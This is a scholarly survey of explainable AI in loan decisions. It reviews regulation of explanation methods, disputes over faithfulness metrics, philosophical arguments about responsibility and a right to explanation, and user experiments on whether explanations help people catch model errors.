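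Regulators could set the method, parameters and reference data in advance and have an independent examiner run the software. This would stop a bank from comparing several explanations of B's refusal and sending the most convenient one. It would also make letters from different banks easier to compare. Bordt and colleagues accept that tests can rule out unreasonable methods and that some parameters have sensible defaults, but they see no objective way to choose among the remaining methods.

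The regulator would also have to decide how to measure faithfulness. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report that the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) found more than 400 metrics for evaluating explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

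Such measures can conflict. Suppose Applicant A, who has a low income and a genuine default, is refused, and the bank's letter gives the default as the only reason. Sufficiency keeps the stated reason and replaces everything else. A high earner with a default would still be refused, so the explanation gets a perfect score. Comprehensiveness replaces only the stated reason. A low earner with a clean record would also be refused, so the explanation gets the worst score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, adds that the results of tests which alter images depend on how much of the image the tester changes at once and what replaces it.

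Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation can narrow these choices. They studied a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting the reasons in its refusal letters, and found that the setting justified some of the procedure's choices but did not settle others. This is a reasonable approach. For example, if the main purpose were to help applicants find errors, a regulator could require lenders to list any recorded fact whose correction would reverse the decision. B's letter would then have to mention the default. A regulator looking for discrimination would need a different standard.

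Independent examiners also have better tools than they did in 2022. Rawal and colleagues propose a test called AXE, which checks whether the features an explanation marks as important are enough to predict the model's output from similar cases. They report that it detected every deliberately misleading explanation in their tests.

A wrong explanation could still pass AXE when features are closely correlated. If all past high earners had clean credit records and all past low earners had defaulted, an explanation that attributed the decisions to income would pass even if the model used only the credit record. Similarly, a global surrogate can match every past decision and still be wrong about B.

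Standards and examiners would therefore remove much of the bank's freedom to choose an explanation after a decision, which is the freedom most open to abuse. They would do less to limit its freedom to choose among equally accurate models beforehand. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate in this way, but in 2022 they knew of no research testing such models in an adversarial setting.

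## Philosophical arguments: does responsibility require an explanation?

The bank's loan officer who signed B's refusal did not know why the model gave a score of 30. Philosophers disagree about whether that makes the officer less responsible for turning down a sound applicant, so it isn't obvious what would change if the officer received a fully accurate explanation with every score. They disagree partly because "responsible" can mean that the officer deserves blame or that the officer owes B an answer. They also disagree about what people must know before they act on a machine's advice.

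### Why a person should make the decision

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue step by step from blame to explanation. In their main example, a company uses software to assess job applicants. The software marks down April, a Black woman, because of her race and gender. Herbert, the human resources manager, follows its recommendation and rejects her.

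Their first premise is that someone should be open to blame for such a decision. The prospect of blame gives managers a reason to take care, and justice also seems to require that someone be open to blame. Baum and colleagues compare April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. Berta has nobody to blame, but people built and used the system that harmed April, so April should be able to demand that one of them admit the wrong and make amends. Baum and colleagues accept that an honest answer might give April part of what she is due, but they think she should also be able to resent someone for the harm.

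The second premise is that a human often has to make the final decision. If the software decided alone, April could blame only the people who built or bought it, and it may be impossible to single out any of them. They may also have been unable to foresee the bias, since developers often lack the data on protected characteristics needed to test for it. The software might even be the least biased that anyone could build, in which case its makers did nothing wrong, even though April was still wronged. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions where the stakes are low, as with film recommendations, or where there is no time to hand over control, as in some self-driving cars.

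This premise is weaker for the bank. A lender that could have used an equally accurate readable model chose to keep its staff ignorant, and B can blame it for that choice. Baum and colleagues exclude this possibility in Herbert's case by assuming that a trustworthy body has accredited the software, so his ignorance is not his fault.

### Knowing what one is doing

The third premise is the knowledge condition, which Baum and colleagues apply separately to each description of an act. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but without an explanation of the recommendation he cannot know that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for discrimination.

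The fourth premise is that an explanation would put him in that position. If Herbert learned that the software relied on April's college, hobbies and postcode, he might recognise that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood mainly Black, and check how the software rated similar candidates.

The argument depends mostly on this premise, and B's case shows how far it holds. An explanation that named the default would show the officer which entry to check, but the officer would still have to check it to learn that it was false. An officer who verified every entry would find the mistake without any explanation. That is easy with two entries, but with 300 the officer probably needs the explanation to know where to look, so the premise is better read as a claim about what people can manage in practice.

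Baum and colleagues also offer a harder case. Herbert has put April among his top three candidates because of her experience, her grades at Yale and a foreign language. The software leaves her out of its top three. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that unexplained advice is pointless when it agrees with the human, and that when it disagrees, it can deprive the human of the knowledge that responsibility requires.

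Both halves of this dilemma are open to challenge. If a reliable system agrees with Herbert, that can give him good reason to be more confident, as a second medical opinion would. If they disagree, he could follow whichever of them has the better track record. Baum and colleagues concede this, but reply that the track records may be equally good and that success in hiring is hard to measure.

A more basic objection is that people are often responsible for decisions they make under uncertainty. A doctor who gets conflicting advice from two specialists may not know which is right, but patients can still blame the doctor for failing to order another test. Herbert knows that software of this kind can have hidden biases. He may not be to blame for discriminating, but he is responsible for how he handled that risk, such as whether he asked a colleague to review the file.

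### Whether the methods can supply reasons

The last premise is that the explanation should preferably consist of reasons. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acted on, whether or not it was true or relevant. Baum and colleagues want explanations to give the system's motivating reasons so that the user can spot its mistakes. They use the term for information that played a certain part in producing the output, without supposing that software is aware of anything. In B's case, the recorded default was a motivating reason for the refusal but not a normative one, because B had not actually defaulted.

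Reasons would help Herbert find the source of a disagreement with the system, which may have different information or give the same fact a different role. Suppose April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The system gives April no credit for the degree and also counts the bribe against her. Herbert, whose own morals are poor, agrees about the degree but thinks that a rich, well-connected family would be useful to the company. The counterfactual "without the bribe, the system would have recommended her" is true, but it does not show Herbert which role the bribe played.

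Feature attributions can also mislead here. Suppose the system adds 20 points for a Yale degree, but nothing if a bribe secured the place, and deducts 10 points for the bribe itself. April's total is −10. Compared with a candidate who has neither the degree nor the bribe, her Shapley values are +10 for the degree and −20 for the bribe. Herbert would conclude that the degree raised April's score, when it added nothing. As with the default in the loan model, one number per feature does not show how two facts interact.

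Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler local model, as LIME does, and taking the reasons from it. But they also require a reason explanation to report information that actually contributed to the recommendation, which LIME does not guarantee. An interpretable model would meet their requirement. With a black box, Herbert could run the system on all four combinations of degree and bribe and see the cancellation in the scores of 0, 20, −10 and −10. He could do this for two facts he already suspects, but not for hundreds.

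A good explanation would also take away Herbert's excuse. *Don't blame me* (2026), a paper on people who oversee AI systems, recommends giving them a real chance to prevent bad outcomes and telling them where their responsibility ends, so that they do not become scapegoats. A loan officer who reads an explanation of every score but has no authority to override the score has knowledge but no control, so the bank would be wrong to blame the officer for the outcome.

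### Explanation as something owed to another person

An officer could understand a refusal fully and still decline to discuss it with B. Coeckelbergh would consider this a failure of responsibility, because people are responsible to someone as well as for something. The people affected by a decision, whom he calls "responsibility patients", may rightly ask why the decision-maker acted as they did. If they cannot ask, others may ask on their behalf.

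Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can really explain their decisions, and sets two conditions for a good explanation. The technology must be transparent enough to support the human's answer, and the human must be willing and able to work out what the other person needs to know. People do not normally expect a complete causal history from each other, so he does not demand one here. He recommends asking those affected what explanations they want. In high-frequency trading and some military systems, decisions happen too fast for anyone to ask why in time, and he thinks society should consider whether to allow that much automation.

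The main premise here is the moral claim that people affected by a decision are entitled to reasons from a person. Explanation methods cannot establish that claim, but they can help meet the technical condition, which is easier to meet than Baum and colleagues' requirement. "The default on your record decided it" would be transparent enough for B if an officer could then discuss the entry and correct it. A, whose default is genuine, may ask why one default should outweigh everything else. The officer would have to answer from the bank's policy, because the model contains no justification for that weighting.

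*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also argues that people who direct AI agents should first have to account for their conduct, and should be exposed to blame only if their account is inadequate.

### Decisions that need explaining

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to any general rule that AI must be explainable. He argues that the need for an explanation depends on whether the particular decision can cause harm. For example, he demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother but not when she suddenly starts to dance, and he thinks it would be odd to require that children in general be explainable. On this view, a decision to refuse a loan needs an explanation whether a person, a rulebook or a neural network made it.

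One of Robbins's examples is a system that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. He argues that the system cannot cause harm, because a patient whose cardiac arrest it misses would have fared no better without it. That is true only if operators stay as alert as before. If they relax because the system has not flagged a call, patients can die as a result of its mistakes.

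Robbins accepts that loan refusals need explanations, but argues that explainable machine learning cannot provide them. His "catch" is that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and a bank that knows this can write the rules itself and does not need machine learning.

The second step fails. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, reply that a law school might decide to consider only college grades and an entrance test without knowing how to weight them, and could use machine learning to find the weights. A reviewer also does not need a full list of acceptable considerations to know that race is unacceptable. The rule lists that Rudin describes are learned from data and readable, so machine learning does not have to be opaque. For loans, these models come close to what Robbins wants.

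Robbins also thinks explanations should go to the person using the system, because an applicant usually cannot judge whether a given debt-to-income ratio justifies a refusal. He is probably right about the ratio, but B is better placed than any expert to recognise that a recorded default never happened.

These objections do not undermine his central point that the decision is what needs explaining. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, develops this point into advice on using opaque systems. He advises against systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because they leave people checking an answer they cannot explain. Opaque AI can still support people in other roles if they can explain the decision without referring to the AI. For instance, the bank could use a neural network to flag credit records that look inconsistent,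 and have officers decide under a written policy. Nobody would need to explain why the network flagged B's file, because the officer could check the entry and give B a complete account of the decision.

### Good reasons without the model's reasons

Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can recover the motivating reasons of a large model, and argue that people affected by its decisions need normative reasons anyway. They compare this to a US appeals court, which usually considers whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound without investigating what actually motivated the judge, who may not know either. They conclude that if a decision has a sufficient ethical justification and the model is reliable, people can trust it without understanding it. If the decision is unjustified, they hold that the people responsible for it are to blame.

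Babic and colleagues apply this to a queue for kidney transplants. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the next 50 to Black patients in their twenties who are in good health. Tom, one of the Black patients, is in 57th place. This order is hard to justify, and people can see that without looking inside the model. A hospital would have to consider need, likely benefit and fairness, and Babic and colleagues think people should do this rather than software.

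This is persuasive for patterns of outcomes. It also works for B to some extent, since a reviewer with the correct record would find no good reason for the refusal and would not need to know how the model reached it. But the comparison with appeals courts fits B's case poorly, because those courts usually accept the facts found at trial. A bank that reviewed refusals in the same way would accept the false default and uphold the decision, so B needs a full rehearing that re-examines the facts.

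The argument assumes that a decision can be judged by the reasons available for it, whatever actually produced it. Discrimination is the difficult case. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan because of a proxy for race, but the applicant's debts would also have justified a refusal. The bank could cite the debts, and a review of that one case would find nothing wrong. Robbins takes the opposite view of a similar example, in which an algorithm correctly labels someone a dangerous criminal, but because of race. Babic and colleagues themselves accept that motives sometimes matter, since they allow that an appeals court would care if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

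They also go too far in dismissing explanation methods. B's counterfactual identifies which fact a justification of the refusal would have to defend, even though it does not provide that justification.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this answerability strict because it applies even if they were not careless and could not have foreseen the harm. He therefore rejects the arguments' usual assumption so far, that someone who is not at fault has little to answer for.

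Kiener's model is a lorry driver who does nothing wrong but, by bad luck, kills a child. It would be callous for the driver to call the death an unlucky event and walk away. The parents may demand an account, and the driver owes them one, even if it is only "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control." Kiener stresses that answerability differs from explainability, because a short, unsophisticated answer can be enough.

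AI usually involves many people in the lorry driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, a car crashes after Carol's software mistakes a gap in the fog for clear weather and speeds up. Dan had fitted the car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, but Carol and Dan both contributed and are both answerable. In B's case, the same is true of everyone from the person who entered the default to the officer who signed. Kiener therefore argues that there is an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap Matthias described.

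Abundance creates its own dilemma, because questioning everyone is impractical and singling out a few people arbitrarily is unjust. Kiener suggests that someone can volunteer, which gives others permission to hold that person answerable without injustice. A bank could do this by naming an executive who will answer for every refusal.

The disputed premise is that causing a harm and having had a duty to guard against it are enough for genuine moral responsibility. Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident reflects nothing about the driver's judgement. Kiener argues that his view best explains what the driver owes the family, but admits that this argument is not conclusive. The accident might instead create a new duty to respond with decency, without making the driver responsible for the death. Kiener sets aside whether the duty is new or old, but this seems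 to matter here.

Even if Kiener is right, his conclusion does not replace that of Baum and colleagues, because they are asking about blame. He replies that with a workable practice of answering, we would not need to seek blame from the start, though an inquiry might still reveal that someone deserved it. April may not accept this reply.

The officer is answerable in Kiener's sense, and so owes B an answer, even without an explanation method. But if the officer can truthfully say only "I followed the score and I don't know what produced it", B gets an acknowledgement and still doesn't know about the default. An explanation would make the answer more useful to B.

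### When an explanation moves the blame

Lima and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations could make accountability worse because of how people react to them. They start from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind their conduct. If a system appears to give reasons for its decisions, people may think it acted on those reasons. It may also seem more intentional and more capable, which both tend to increase blame. People already blame algorithms that make bail decisions about as much as they blame human judges, and Lima and colleagues expect people to blame explainable systems more than opaque ones.

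Blame may also fall on the decision-subject. A counterfactual such as "with a higher income, you would have got the loan" can suggest that the applicant controlled the outcome. If the applicant does not follow the advice, or follows it and fails, they may look responsible for the next refusal. Lima and colleagues call this control false, because the applicant did not choose the model, the threshold or the explanation. Developers can then blame the system or the applicant and avoid scrutiny themselves. They could do this deliberately, but it could also happen without bad intentions.

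This creates a problem for Baum and colleagues, whose explanations would present a recommendation as based on the system's reasons. Lima and colleagues fear that such wording will make the system look like an agent. The bank could reduce this risk by writing "we refused your application because our records show a default", which gives the same fact and names the party that has to defend it.

The argument depends on the psychological premise that explanations shift blame towards the system or the applicant and away from developers. Lima and colleagues inferred this from research on blame, intention and reliance on algorithms, but did not test it in the paper. Researchers could test it by giving people identical accounts of a harmful decision, adding a post-hoc explanation for a randomly chosen half, and asking how much control and blame they assign to the system, the applicant, the developer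 and the deployer.

Higher blame for the system would confirm only part of the argument, since people can blame a machine more without blaming its makers less. If people who saw an explanation blamed the developers as much as people who didn't, or more, the claim that explanations shield developers would be wrong, at least for that kind of case. The experiment should also include an interpretable model. Lima and colleagues recommend such models as a remedy, but a readable list of rules might give applicants the same false sense of control.

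## Philosophical arguments: are people owed an explanation of decisions about them?

Applicant B, who was refused a loan because of a falsely recorded default, would want an explanation even if no one at the bank was to blame. Several philosophers therefore ask what decision-makers owe the decision-subject, the person the decision is about, rather than what a loan officer must know to be responsible.

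### A right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have a moral right to explanations from powerful institutions. She holds that rights limit what decision-makers may do. A proposed right qualifies only if it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, protects it better than the alternatives would, and imposes no burden that anyone could reasonably reject.

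Vredenburgh calls this interest informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests to an institution and pursue them within its rules. Josef K., in Kafka's *The Trial*, lacks this ability because he never learns the charge against him or how the court works. He cannot defend himself or work out how he might have avoided punishment. Vredenburgh also describes a complex, secret model that Washington, D.C., introduced in 2009 to score its teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

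Informed self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, planning around them, and getting mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. Applicant A, who really did default, needs to plan, while B needs a correction. These abilities depend on each other, since A would be unwise to spend years rebuilding a credit record with no way to correct errors in it.

The right to an explanation applies to institutions where some people set rules for others who cannot realistically opt out, including private firms that control access to important goods. It applies whether or not the institution uses software, because a bureaucracy can be just as opaque.

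Vredenburgh wants institutions to state the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can influence rules or challenge their misuse. This is closer to a justification than to a statement of causes. To plan, people need both the rule and facts about what generally leads to the result it rewards, so the bank might tell A what helps borrowers repay. Vredenburgh prefers such facts to counterfactuals about the model, partly because they encourage people to become better borrowers rather than just look like better borrowers. A still needs the rule, because A could become far more likely to repay and yet fail under a model that considers only income and defaults.

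One objection is that people need only evidence that something went wrong. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs. Every employer used a personality test, and every one rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, but had received no complaints about his behaviour at work since the diagnosis. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on the test result alone.

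Vredenburgh replies that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would need to know why the employer considered the score relevant before they could see what was wrong with using it. This is only partly convincing, because Behm's father managed without knowing the employer's reasons. The case therefore supports free expert help at least as strongly as it supports explanations.

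### What the right would cost

Vredenburgh's proposal includes free experts because she accepts that explanations can be too burdensome to provide. A simple explanation may leave out what an applicant needs, but tailoring one to each applicant would require the bank to collect extensive data and document every detail. She wants institutions to describe their rules in general terms and experts to help people use the descriptions. The experts would also see many cases, so they could notice if employers kept rejecting people like Behm.

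Her best example is an Australian scheme to find people who had been overpaid benefits. The software spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in months when they had earned none, and many received false debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the notices without knowing how the software had handled their own cases.

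A general description was enough there because the rule was at fault. B's problem is a false fact, which a general description of a model with 300 inputs might never mention. An expert with access to B's file could find it. Vredenburgh cites an Indiana pilot programme that automated welfare decisions. People received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing.

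Vredenburgh expects institutions to describe complex models with surrogates, which can be wrong about B even if they match every past decision. She tolerates some inaccuracy, but less when the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes things people are entitled to. In those cases, she thinks the right to explanation forbids opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. She considers credit such an entitlement when she discusses US law. A lender that could not summarise its model accurately would then have to use a readable one, which is close to Rudin's conclusion.

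An explanation also doesn't help someone challenge a decision if nobody will hear the challenge. Vredenburgh accepts this and treats the right to an explanation as one of several rights that support each other, including a right of appeal. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that writing on accountability has confused explanation with contestation. An applicant may learn that the bank refused a loan because of "insufficient credit history" and still be unable to show that the refusal was wrong. The paper proposes giving people access to evidence during appeals and disputes, before any court case.

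### Duties to the public and to the applicant

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the public. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his argument that organisations govern people when they use computers to settle, apply and enforce rules, and that this power is legitimate only if they answer to the whole community for it. If a government made decisions in secret, even good ones, its citizens could not tell whether it was following proper procedures or had any right to decide.

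Lazar wants these organisations to reveal their decision rules and to show that their training data was suitable evidence, that their process is robust, and that they make the right decisions for the right reasons. They would not have to explain every decision to the person concerned. If full publicity would help people cheat, they could explain the system to the public's representatives instead.

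That last option is useful because claims about cheating can be self-serving. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) predicts that decision-makers who benefit from secrecy will exaggerate the risk that people will game a system. It adds that designers may deliberately choose an opaque model for a job that a transparent one could do nearly as well.

Lazar's argument fits a welfare agency better than a bank, because a bank does not obviously govern its applicants. The argument also does little for B, since the public could check the bank's system and find it legitimate without anyone noticing one false entry.

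Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the individuals they make decisions about. Some of these duties are about how decision-makers treat evidence, and others are about how they act on it. The duties about evidence concern accuracy, ignoring available evidence, and using morally inadmissible evidence. On such a view, a bank that refused to look at B's proof would wrong B. It could also wrong A by relying on A's religion, even if A would never have repaid the loan.

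This account has an advantage over Vredenburgh's, because the bank's duty does not depend on whether the applicant can use an explanation. But considering someone's case differs from explaining the result, since a careless officer might still send a full and accurate letter and a careful one might send nothing. The two are connected because staff who cannot tell what a model relied on cannot tell whether it ignored evidence or used something inadmissible. Grant and colleagues conclude that such failures weigh heavily against opaque systems, but they do not rule out ever using one.

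Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, also start from duties. They hold that moral duties exist between people who could in principle change places, as a bank employee and an applicant could. Software cannot change places with either of them, so the employee has to understand and adopt the reasons for a refusal before giving them to the applicant.

### Can institutions supply the right explanations?

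Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations could help people plan, check decisions for fairness and notice wider social harm, but doubts that institutions can provide explanations good enough for these purposes. A useful explanation has to identify a difference maker, a factor without which the decision would have gone the other way, and be detailed enough to answer the person's question.

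For instance, a lender might truthfully tell a rejected applicant that a longer loan history would have changed the decision. The applicant would still not know whether the lender valued a long history as a sign of responsible borrowing or only because it is correlated with wealth. Using loan history as a stand-in for wealth would be less fair and could entrench existing inequality.

Taylor considers it an open question whether anyone can reliably identify difference makers in complex models, and adds that it may make no sense to ask software for its reasons. The first worry is weaker when someone can query the model, because rerunning B's application with a clean record can establish that the default made the difference. Rerunning it would not reveal why the bank counts defaults so heavily, but Vredenburgh asks the bank, not the model, for those reasons. Taylor replies that companies often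 keep their reasons secret too. They do, but they can choose to disclose them, and a right to explanation would oblige them to.

The remaining objection is the burden on institutions, which Taylor thinks would face far more scrutiny under the right than anyone ever applied to bank managers or actuaries. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without knowing how it does so. This approach would suit a regulator but would not help B, because one clerical error does not show up as a pattern. Taylor also admits that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

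Other critics doubt that individuals could use the explanations. According to Huang and Grote, Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that interpreting algorithmic explanations takes statistical literacy and subject knowledge that lay people may not have. They would prefer independent institutions to establish that a model is safe, much as they do for medicines. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) adds that a right to explanation puts the burden of challenging bad decisions on the people affected, few of whom have ever used their existing right to request their data.

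The difficulty depends on what the explanation contains. B would have to know about reference applicants and averages to interpret an attribution of −20 for a default, but needs no statistics to recognise that "your record shows a default" is false. Grote and Paulo's objection is therefore strong against sending applicants SHAP output, but weak against telling them which recorded facts the bank used.

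Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but reject a general right to them as often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Huang and Grote group this with the objection that the right demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good science currently offer. On the other side, Vredenburgh points out that several legal systems already require institutions to give reasons, so the burden cannot always be intolerable. Both sides could be right, since a duty to explain credit refusals does not imply a duty to explain every automated decision.

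### Asking more of machines than of people

The complaint about cost often comes with another, which Huang and Grote trace to Zerilli and colleagues (2019), that it is a double standard to demand more explanation from software than from people. People cannot inspect a human loan officer's brain, and they normally accept a few reasons instead of a complete causal history.

Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that humans and AI systems are not equally opaque. People tend to make their later conduct fit the reasons they give. An officer who tells B that the bank never lends to defaulters is under some pressure to treat the next defaulter the same way, but a program that generates explanations for a separate model puts no such pressure on that model.

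Taylor reports that Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard, arguing that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than human beings. One possible reason, offered by Vredenburgh, is that explanations are easier to produce for algorithms than for people. An analyst can rerun a model on an altered application in seconds, but an officer who has already refused B cannot decide the case afresh.

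B asks which facts the bank relied on, what its policy is and who can change the decision. A bank with only human officers should be able to answer these questions, so B's request involves no double standard. The parity argument counts, however, against anyone who demands a full account of a neural network's calculations.

### Justification, recourse and contestability

Huang and Grote (2026) divide the purposes of explanation into justification, recourse and contestability. They use "justification" to mean showing that an institution's use of a model is defensible at all. Developers and the institution must provide the evidence for this, which is the model's overall track record and the fairness of its design, because ordinary applicants cannot test a model's reliability. Recourse and contestability concern one person's case, such as A's wish for a future loan or B's wish to undo a refusal.

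They define contestability as providing information that someone can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information need not describe the inside of the model or prove an error. It only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. This low standard matters because Freiesleben and colleagues proved that a conflict between a counterfactual and a sound rule may show only that the model is wrong about someone similar, which could justify a review but not a reversal.

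A person seeking recourse assumes the decision is correct and wants advice, while a person contesting it suspects a mistake that the institution may prefer to hide. Huang and Grote examine whether counterfactuals would expose three kinds of failure.

| What went wrong | Counterfactual that could expose it | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "With a higher personality score, you would have got an interview" | Proof that an illness lowered the score and did not matter for the job |
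| A general pattern does not fit this person | "If you were not vegan, your predicted risk of chronic fatigue would not be high" | Medical facts that the model did not consider |
| A wrong input or calculation | "With a debt-to-income ratio below this level, you would have got the mortgage" | The correct ratio |

The counterfactual "If you were white, you would have got an interview" may be sufficient grounds for a discrimination challenge, even if a smaller change, such as another year's experience, would also have worked. But software built for recourse would leave it out, because such software suggests only changes that people can make. The features that institutions must not use are often ones that people cannot change, so a single counterfactual will rarely serve both purposes.

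There may also be many counterfactuals to check. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if you changed only her race or only her gender, but accept a white man with the same record. With five forbidden yes-or-no characteristics, there are 31 ways to change one or more. Even checking them all would miss a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for race.

Huang and Grote use the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model classes as at high risk of chronic fatigue, to show how a general pattern can fit an individual poorly. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and tiredness. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so this reasoning does not apply. The prediction may still be right, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. The counterfactual shows Yaojun which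 pattern to question, but only someone with medical knowledge could judge whether the result should change.

The last kind of failure is closest to B's. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it overstates her debt-to-income ratio, perhaps through a typing error, old data or a wrong formula. If the bank told her the ratio she needed, she could calculate that she already had it. But a counterfactual about her savings or the size of the loan might be equally true, and would hide the mistake.

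Huang and Grote recommend asking applicants to confirm their recorded data, which is simpler than searching for a revealing counterfactual. They go too far in saying that this guarantees finding any input error. Applicants may overlook one wrong entry among hundreds, and they could detect a faulty formula only if the bank also showed them the ratio it had calculated.

### A limited number of questions

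Because no single counterfactual fits every complaint, Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. Behm could ask what would have happened with a higher personality score, then with a different race. The employer could no longer choose the one explanation that suited it. Freiesleben and colleagues propose similar what-if access but pay less attention to the help people would need.

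Questions are limited because enough answers could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. A limit per person is only a partial safeguard, since 1,000 applicants with ten questions each could pool 10,000 answers. Pooling could also help an honest adviser find patterns that no single applicant would see, so a bank that blocked it would weaken the scheme.

A limit also disadvantages people who don't know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who sees a doctor about a headache and knows every detail of their own life but not which detail matters. Huang and Grote suggest publishing a summary of the features the model relies on most, and providing caseworkers who know the model and earlier disputes. Caseworkers cost money, and Huang and Grote don't settle how much spending is acceptable. They also warn that privileged people are better able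 to use knowledge of a model to get the result they want.

The bank should show applicants their data before taking their questions. B would need to ask only one question, about a clean record, but would not think to ask it without knowing that the bank had recorded a default. Seeing the data first would also let applicants save their questions for what it does not reveal. The bank would have to answer honestly, and applicants could not easily check that it had. The proposal also assumes that the decision is fully automated. If an officer has the final say, a different score shows only what the model would have recommended.

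The available methods are most useful for recourse. Counterfactuals can give A a target if the suggested changes are possible and the bank does not replace the model in the meantime. The methods help someone contest a decision mainly when that person already suspects a particular fact or forbidden feature and can choose the question. They do least to justify the bank's use of the model, because that justification depends on the model's track record and on people giving reasons for the bank's policy. If the bank could make only one reform, showing applicants the data it holds on them would help B more than any explanation method would. It would not help A, whose data is correct and who is still entitled to ask why one default should count for so much.

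## Experiments with people: catching errors and assigning blame

If the loan officer had seen an explanation of B's score, they might have checked the recorded default and found it was false. Or they might have decided that a default was a good reason to refuse a loan, and signed the letter with more confidence. Which is more likely depends on how people behave, so philosophical arguments cannot settle it. Researchers have run experiments on this, and on whom people blame when an AI system that gives explanations causes harm.

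### Noticing a model's mistakes

Explanations should help people follow a model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A person and a model could then be more accurate together than either is alone. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a review of user studies, calls this complementary team performance.

Two large studies from 2021 gave reasons to doubt that explanations have this effect. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reported a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's estimates, while others also saw how it calculated them. Seeing a simple calculation helped people predict the model's estimates. But people who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently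 because they had too much to take in. This counts against the idea that errors are easy to spot in a readable model. The participants were not property valuers, though, and an expert might know which figures to question.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive. Working with the AI made people more accurate. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The participants were online workers with little at stake, so they may have had less reason to check the AI's answers than a doctor or a loan officer would.

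Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. The experiments differed in many ways, so explanations may still help with particular tasks.

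### Why an explanation might make things worse

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons behind these disappointing results. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants made a judgement, saw the AI's advice and could then change their minds. About half, chosen at random, also saw a SHAP explanation. The AI was originally 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that its advice was right only half the time.

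Over the 12 tasks, participants made on average about 1.0 harmful switch, giving up a correct answer to follow wrong advice, and about 0.6 helpful switches, giving up a wrong answer to follow correct advice.

People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. In a statistical model, higher transparency ratings went with fewer harmful switches when trust and responsibility were held constant (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these went with more harmful switches (+0.428 together). The net result was +0.173, so people who rated the AI as more transparent made slightly more harmful switches overall.

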